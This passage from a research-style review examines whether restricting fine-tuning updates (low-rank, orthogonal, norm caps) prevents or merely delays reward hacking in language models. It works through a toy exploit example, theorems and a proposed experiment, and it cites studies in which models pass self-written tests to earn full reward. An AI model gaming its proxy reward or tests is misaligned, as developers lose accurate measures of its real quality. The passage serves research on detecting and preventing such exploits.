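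With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best model multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the good answer rises to 0.20 and that of the exploit to 0.06, so the true reward improves to 0.14. The true reward is 0.06 at $\beta = 0.5$ and −0.70 at $\beta = 0.25$, because the model then gives the exploit 84 percent of the time. The true reward peaks at 0.144, near $\beta = 0.82$.

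A restriction that shrinks all changes by the same factor only moves the model back along this path. For example, halving every change in log probability has the same effect as strengthening the penalty from $\beta = 0.5$ to $\beta = 1$, which more than doubles the true reward.

If the exploit's probability is capped at 0.01, training can only shift probability from the ordinary answer to the good one, and the true reward can reach 0.98. The table, which lists true rewards, also includes two restrictions that each leave the model a single free number. One keeps the exploit's probability at a ninth of the good answer's, and the other keeps the good answer's probability at a tenth of the ordinary answer's.

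| KL penalty weight | No restriction | Exploit capped at 0.01 | Exploit at a ninth of good | Good at a tenth of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.70 | 0.83 | 0.72 | −0.95 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

The last two restrictions are equally severe but have opposite effects. The first lets the exploit grow only if the good answer grows nine times as much, so any update that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward. Under the second, the good answer can't grow relative to the ordinary one. The proxy reward can then rise only through the exploit, and the true reward falls from the start.

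The cap requires someone to know which answer is the exploit, and a developer who knew that could correct the reward instead. Geometric restrictions are attractive because they might exclude exploits that nobody has identified. But this depends on whether restricting updates to a rotation, a low rank or a set of clean directions happens to link the exploit to useful behavior, which linear algebra doesn't guarantee.

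### Small sets of models can still be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable on a set of models if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of models in the set in opposite orders. They prove that a proxy is hackable on any set that contains some model and all models with sufficiently similar answer probabilities. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks the whole set exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every model in the set.

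The three-answer example shows why a tighter KL limit doesn't help. Moving probability $\delta$ from the ordinary answer to the exploit raises the proxy reward by $2\delta$ and lowers the true reward by $\delta$, however small $\delta$ is. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only models with nearly optimal reward doesn't help either, because the set of those models also has volume.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two one-number restrictions because their models lie on a line, which has no volume. On one line the proxy and the true reward agree about every pair of models, and on the other they disagree about every pair. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real language models either. They have far fewer weights than there are possible texts to continue, so even full fine-tuning can't make every small change to their probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that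 weight restrictions must fail. Skalse and colleagues also point out that training may not find the exploit even when a proxy is hackable.

An earlier theorem states that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of models, such as a few saved checkpoints. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by excluding sets that lie on a single line. For example, a proxy can rank two models of different quality correctly, reverse them or give them equal scores, and none of these is both informative and imperfect. Even the corrected theorem does not establish whether the proxy that developers actually have is safe.

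### Distance limits the error but doesn't rank the risk

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Vansh Wahi studies the gap $g(\pi)$, a model's average proxy reward minus its average true reward. Suppose some non-decreasing function $\varepsilon$ limits the gap at each distance from the reference model:

$$|g(\pi)| \le \varepsilon\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

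Then no model within a distance $D$ can have a gap above $\varepsilon(D)$. This follows immediately from the assumption, so the difficulty lies in finding a useful $\varepsilon$ for a real reward model. If the proxy's errors on single answers all lie in a range of width $M$, Pinsker's inequality gives an explicit bound:

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_{\text{ref}})| \le M \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}$$

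In the three-answer example, the proxy scores two answers correctly and overrates the exploit by 3, so $M = 3$. At a penalty weight of 1, the KL divergence is 0.12, so the gap can grow by at most 0.75, and it grows by 0.15. At a weight of 0.25, the divergence is 3.67 and the bound on the gap's growth is 4.1, which is larger than any gap possible in this example.

The bound can sometimes prove that an improvement is real. The true reward is the proxy reward minus the gap, so if the proxy reward rises by more than the bound, the true reward must have risen too. This test is often inconclusive. At a weight of 1, for example, the true reward improved, but the proxy reward rose by only 0.21, well below the bound of 0.75.

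Wahi also proves that if every model reachable under one restriction is reachable under another, the first restriction can't have the larger worst-case gap. This applies to rank-8 and rank-32 updates of the same matrices, and to a tight and a loose norm cap. It doesn't rank orthogonal updates against low-rank ones, because neither set contains the other. The result concerns the worst reachable model, not the one training finds. For example, keeping the good answer at a tenth of the ordinary one only removes models from the unrestricted set, but at a penalty weight of 1 it lowers the final true reward from 0.14 to 0.02.

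A restriction that keeps a model closer to the reference model can still allow a larger gap between proxy and true reward. Suppose the reference model gives three worthless answers equally often, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1 and the others 0. One restriction allows only the reference model and a model with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Another allows only the reference model and a model with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first permits a KL divergence of up to 0.280 from the reference model, and the second only 0.013. But the largest gap is 0.33 under the first and 0.40 under the second, because only the second allows a model that gives the wrongly rewarded answer more often than the reference model does. The true reward is always zero here, so the larger gap doesn't involve a fall in quality.

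Wahi also works through an example with five answers and a starting true reward of 0.31. A restricted method can change the probabilities only in one fixed pattern, and by at most 2. When the proxy overrates two rare answers, this method raises the true reward to 0.60, while choosing the best of n samples lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. When the proxy instead overrates the most common answer, the same restriction allows the true reward to fall to 0.04.

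Even the good result is partly a delay, because the fixed pattern still leads to the exploit and the limit only stops the method before it gets there. With a limit of 4 instead of 2, the same formula would give a true reward of 0.40 with the first proxy.

### Why limits on weights are poor limits on behavior

These results are about answer probabilities, whereas geometric restrictions limit weights. In the three-answer example, the model computes a score for each answer and then converts the scores to probabilities. To raise the exploit's probability from 1 to 84 percent, training must raise its score by 8 relative to the ordinary answer's. If the last layer computes that score from an internal vector of length 100, a weight change of length 0.08 along the vector is enough. Even a change of length 5 has no effect on this prompt if it is at right angles to the vector. A norm cap of 0.01 would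 stop the exploit, since the score could then rise by only 1, but it would limit the good answer's score just as tightly.

Experiments on forgetting support the same conclusion. In *RL's Razor*, KL divergence predicted forgetting more consistently than the size of the weight changes, their sparsity or the rank of the gradients. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in language models.

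KL divergence doesn't reliably predict forgetting either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports moderate positive correlations between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, and often negative ones on another. Each correlation came from only six models. A restriction on weights therefore needs direct tests of behavior, whatever theoretical limit it places on distance.

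### What a delay is worth

A delay gives developers more time to stop training before the model gets worse. Suppose training follows the unrestricted path in the three-answer example, with $1/\beta$ rising by 0.1 per step. The true reward stays above 0.13 for about 8 steps. A restriction that slows training tenfold keeps it there for 78. Developers who evaluate the model every 30 steps would probably miss the 8-step window but would always catch the 78-step one. The restriction wouldn't improve on the unrestricted run's best model, but it would make developers much more likely to get that model.

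This works only if an independent measure of quality shows when to stop. In the example, the true reward peaks when the proxy reward is 0.40, and the proxy reward then keeps rising towards 2. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar pattern in practice, with the independent score on science questions falling 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The training loss is not a reliable guide to when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule that stopped runs when the loss leveled off, and only about 52 percent of the stops were correct, because the loss behaved similarly in healthy and exploiting runs.

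One proposed warning sign is the ratio of the reward to the square root of the KL divergence, which developers can monitor without an independent measure of quality. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* found that the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence up to a value of about 0.4, then flattened or fell. Win rates dropped at larger divergences. Monitoring this ratio may be useful, but developers would still have to check it against real quality for each new model and reward.

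Even with good measurements, the first decline in true reward isn't always the right place to stop. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a broad class of methods that sample several answers and select one by its proxy reward, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, and in the last case stopping at the first decline would be a mistake. Their algorithm for finding the turning point needs data on the true reward, and the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training.

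Measuring more often may take less compute than slowing the run. *EvalStop* saved 24 percent of the compute when it evaluated after every 5 percent of planned training, but less than 1 percent when it evaluated after every 30 percent, because it then detected the decline too late. Repeatedly using the independent measure to decide when to stop can also turn it into a second proxy, so Wahi recommends keeping a final test set out of those decisions.

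### An experiment that could tell them apart

A convincing experiment would include:

- a restricted run and a free run, both continued to the same proxy reward or until the proxy reward has clearly stopped rising;
- a non-geometric control that trains the same matrices with the same number of parameters, such as unconstrained blocks in place of rotations or random directions in place of clean ones;
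- a separately tuned learning rate for each method;
- several runs with different random seeds for each method;
- checkpoints throughout, with measurements of KL divergence, proxy reward and true reward.

If the restricted run's frontier is better than the free run's but not the control's, the benefit comes from lower capacity or smaller steps. Only a better frontier than both would be evidence that the geometry itself helps.

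In the three-answer example, when the proxy reward is 0.83, the true reward is 0.06 without a restriction and 0.80 with the cap on the exploit. The capped model has drifted further at that point, with a KL divergence of 1.50 compared with 0.92. At a divergence of 0.92, its true reward is 0.63, still higher than the unrestricted model's 0.06. At equal proxy reward, choosing the model that drifted less would therefore select the worse one.

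The capped model also can't reach a proxy reward above 1.01, while the free one can approach 2. A restriction that prevents the exploit may therefore look like a failure to learn. A restriction that only slows learning looks the same until the run catches up. To tell the two apart, researchers could continue the run, raise its learning rate, or train the restricted model directly on examples of the exploit. If the model learned the exploit easily from examples, the restriction wouldn't rule it out, and longer reinforcement learning might find it too.

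*ViCo* (2026) includes a small version of the longer run, though it tests a reward for recreating charts in code, not a weight restriction. The researchers doubled the usual training length to 2,000 steps. The training reward and GPT-4o's independent ratings mostly rose together, but the ratings slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. The researchers interpret this as a plateau without reward hacking, but such a small decline could be either noise or the start of over-optimization.

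### Common confounds

Several ordinary differences between runs can make a delay look like prevention, or make an ineffective restriction look useful.

| Confound | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The restricted model may simply learn more slowly | Tune it for each method and compare at equal proxy reward |
| Capacity | Fewer trainable parameters or matrices can limit all learning | Use a non-geometric method of equal size |
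| Step size | A projection may shrink the gradient as well as turn it | Match gradient lengths and try random directions |
| Run length | The run may end before the exploit takes over | Continue until the proxy reward levels off |
| Random variation | The exploit may appear late by chance | Repeat each run with several seeds |
| Prompts and sampling | Order and number of answers affect when training finds the exploit | Use the same prompts, order and sample counts |
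| Borrowed baseline | A published model may differ in data and settings | Train every model in the same experiment |
| Biased evaluation | The judge may share the proxy's errors, or a length limit may favor short answers | Use a separate judge and generous limits |
| Choice of checkpoint | The best of many noisy scores favors steadier runs | Choose and test checkpoints on different data |

The learning rate is an especially common problem. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA and PiSSA, on supervised tasks. With each method tuned, the best scores were within 1 to 2 percent of one another. In one comparison, the best learning rates for LoRA and PiSSA differed by a factor of ten. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA methods, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate.

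Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, provide the best evidence on how much the timing of an exploit varies. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems in 325 runs, most of which let the model write its own tests and earn full reward by passing them. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit the loophole. Every run used rank-32 LoRA, so limiting updates to that rank didn't prevent the exploits.

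The onset varied a lot even between runs with identical settings. The researchers repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The prediction was off by an average of 24 percent across eight training recipes, and by 45 percent for one recipe. An experiment with one run per method therefore can't show that a restriction causes a modest delay.

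Changes unrelated to geometry can also cause large delays. Reordering the same problems delayed the onset of hacking by 97 percent on average compared with four ordinary orderings. Lowering the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 may have kept hacking below half of the answers in most runs. The prediction error for that recipe was exactly zero, which would be expected if most runs never reached the onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead.

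An unmatched baseline can be just as misleading. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, a model trained with PPO and LoRA scored 39.4 percent on a test of factual accuracy, while a fully fine-tuned model scored 34.5 percent. But the fully fine-tuned model was a checkpoint that another group had released, so LoRA's low rank may not explain the difference.

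### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to combine all of these controls. Ackermann and colleagues come closest in one respect, because they compared reference resets with a theoretically equivalent fixed penalty, but resets don't restrict the form or size of the weight update. Bini and colleagues used a non-orthogonal control of equal capacity, but for image generation rather than reward exploitation. Deng and colleagues had no control with random directions in their TDGA experiment, and they used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method.

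*RL's Razor* offers a fair way to compare methods. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, plotted performance on the new task against performance on old ones, and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised training could reach. The same approach would work with proxy reward and true reward on the axes. The programming problems from *SimHack* would suit this test because ten runs per recipe already exist for rank-32 LoRA. New runs at other ranks and with full fine-tuning as the unrestricted baseline, each with a tuned learning rate, would provide much of the missing evidence on low-rank updates.
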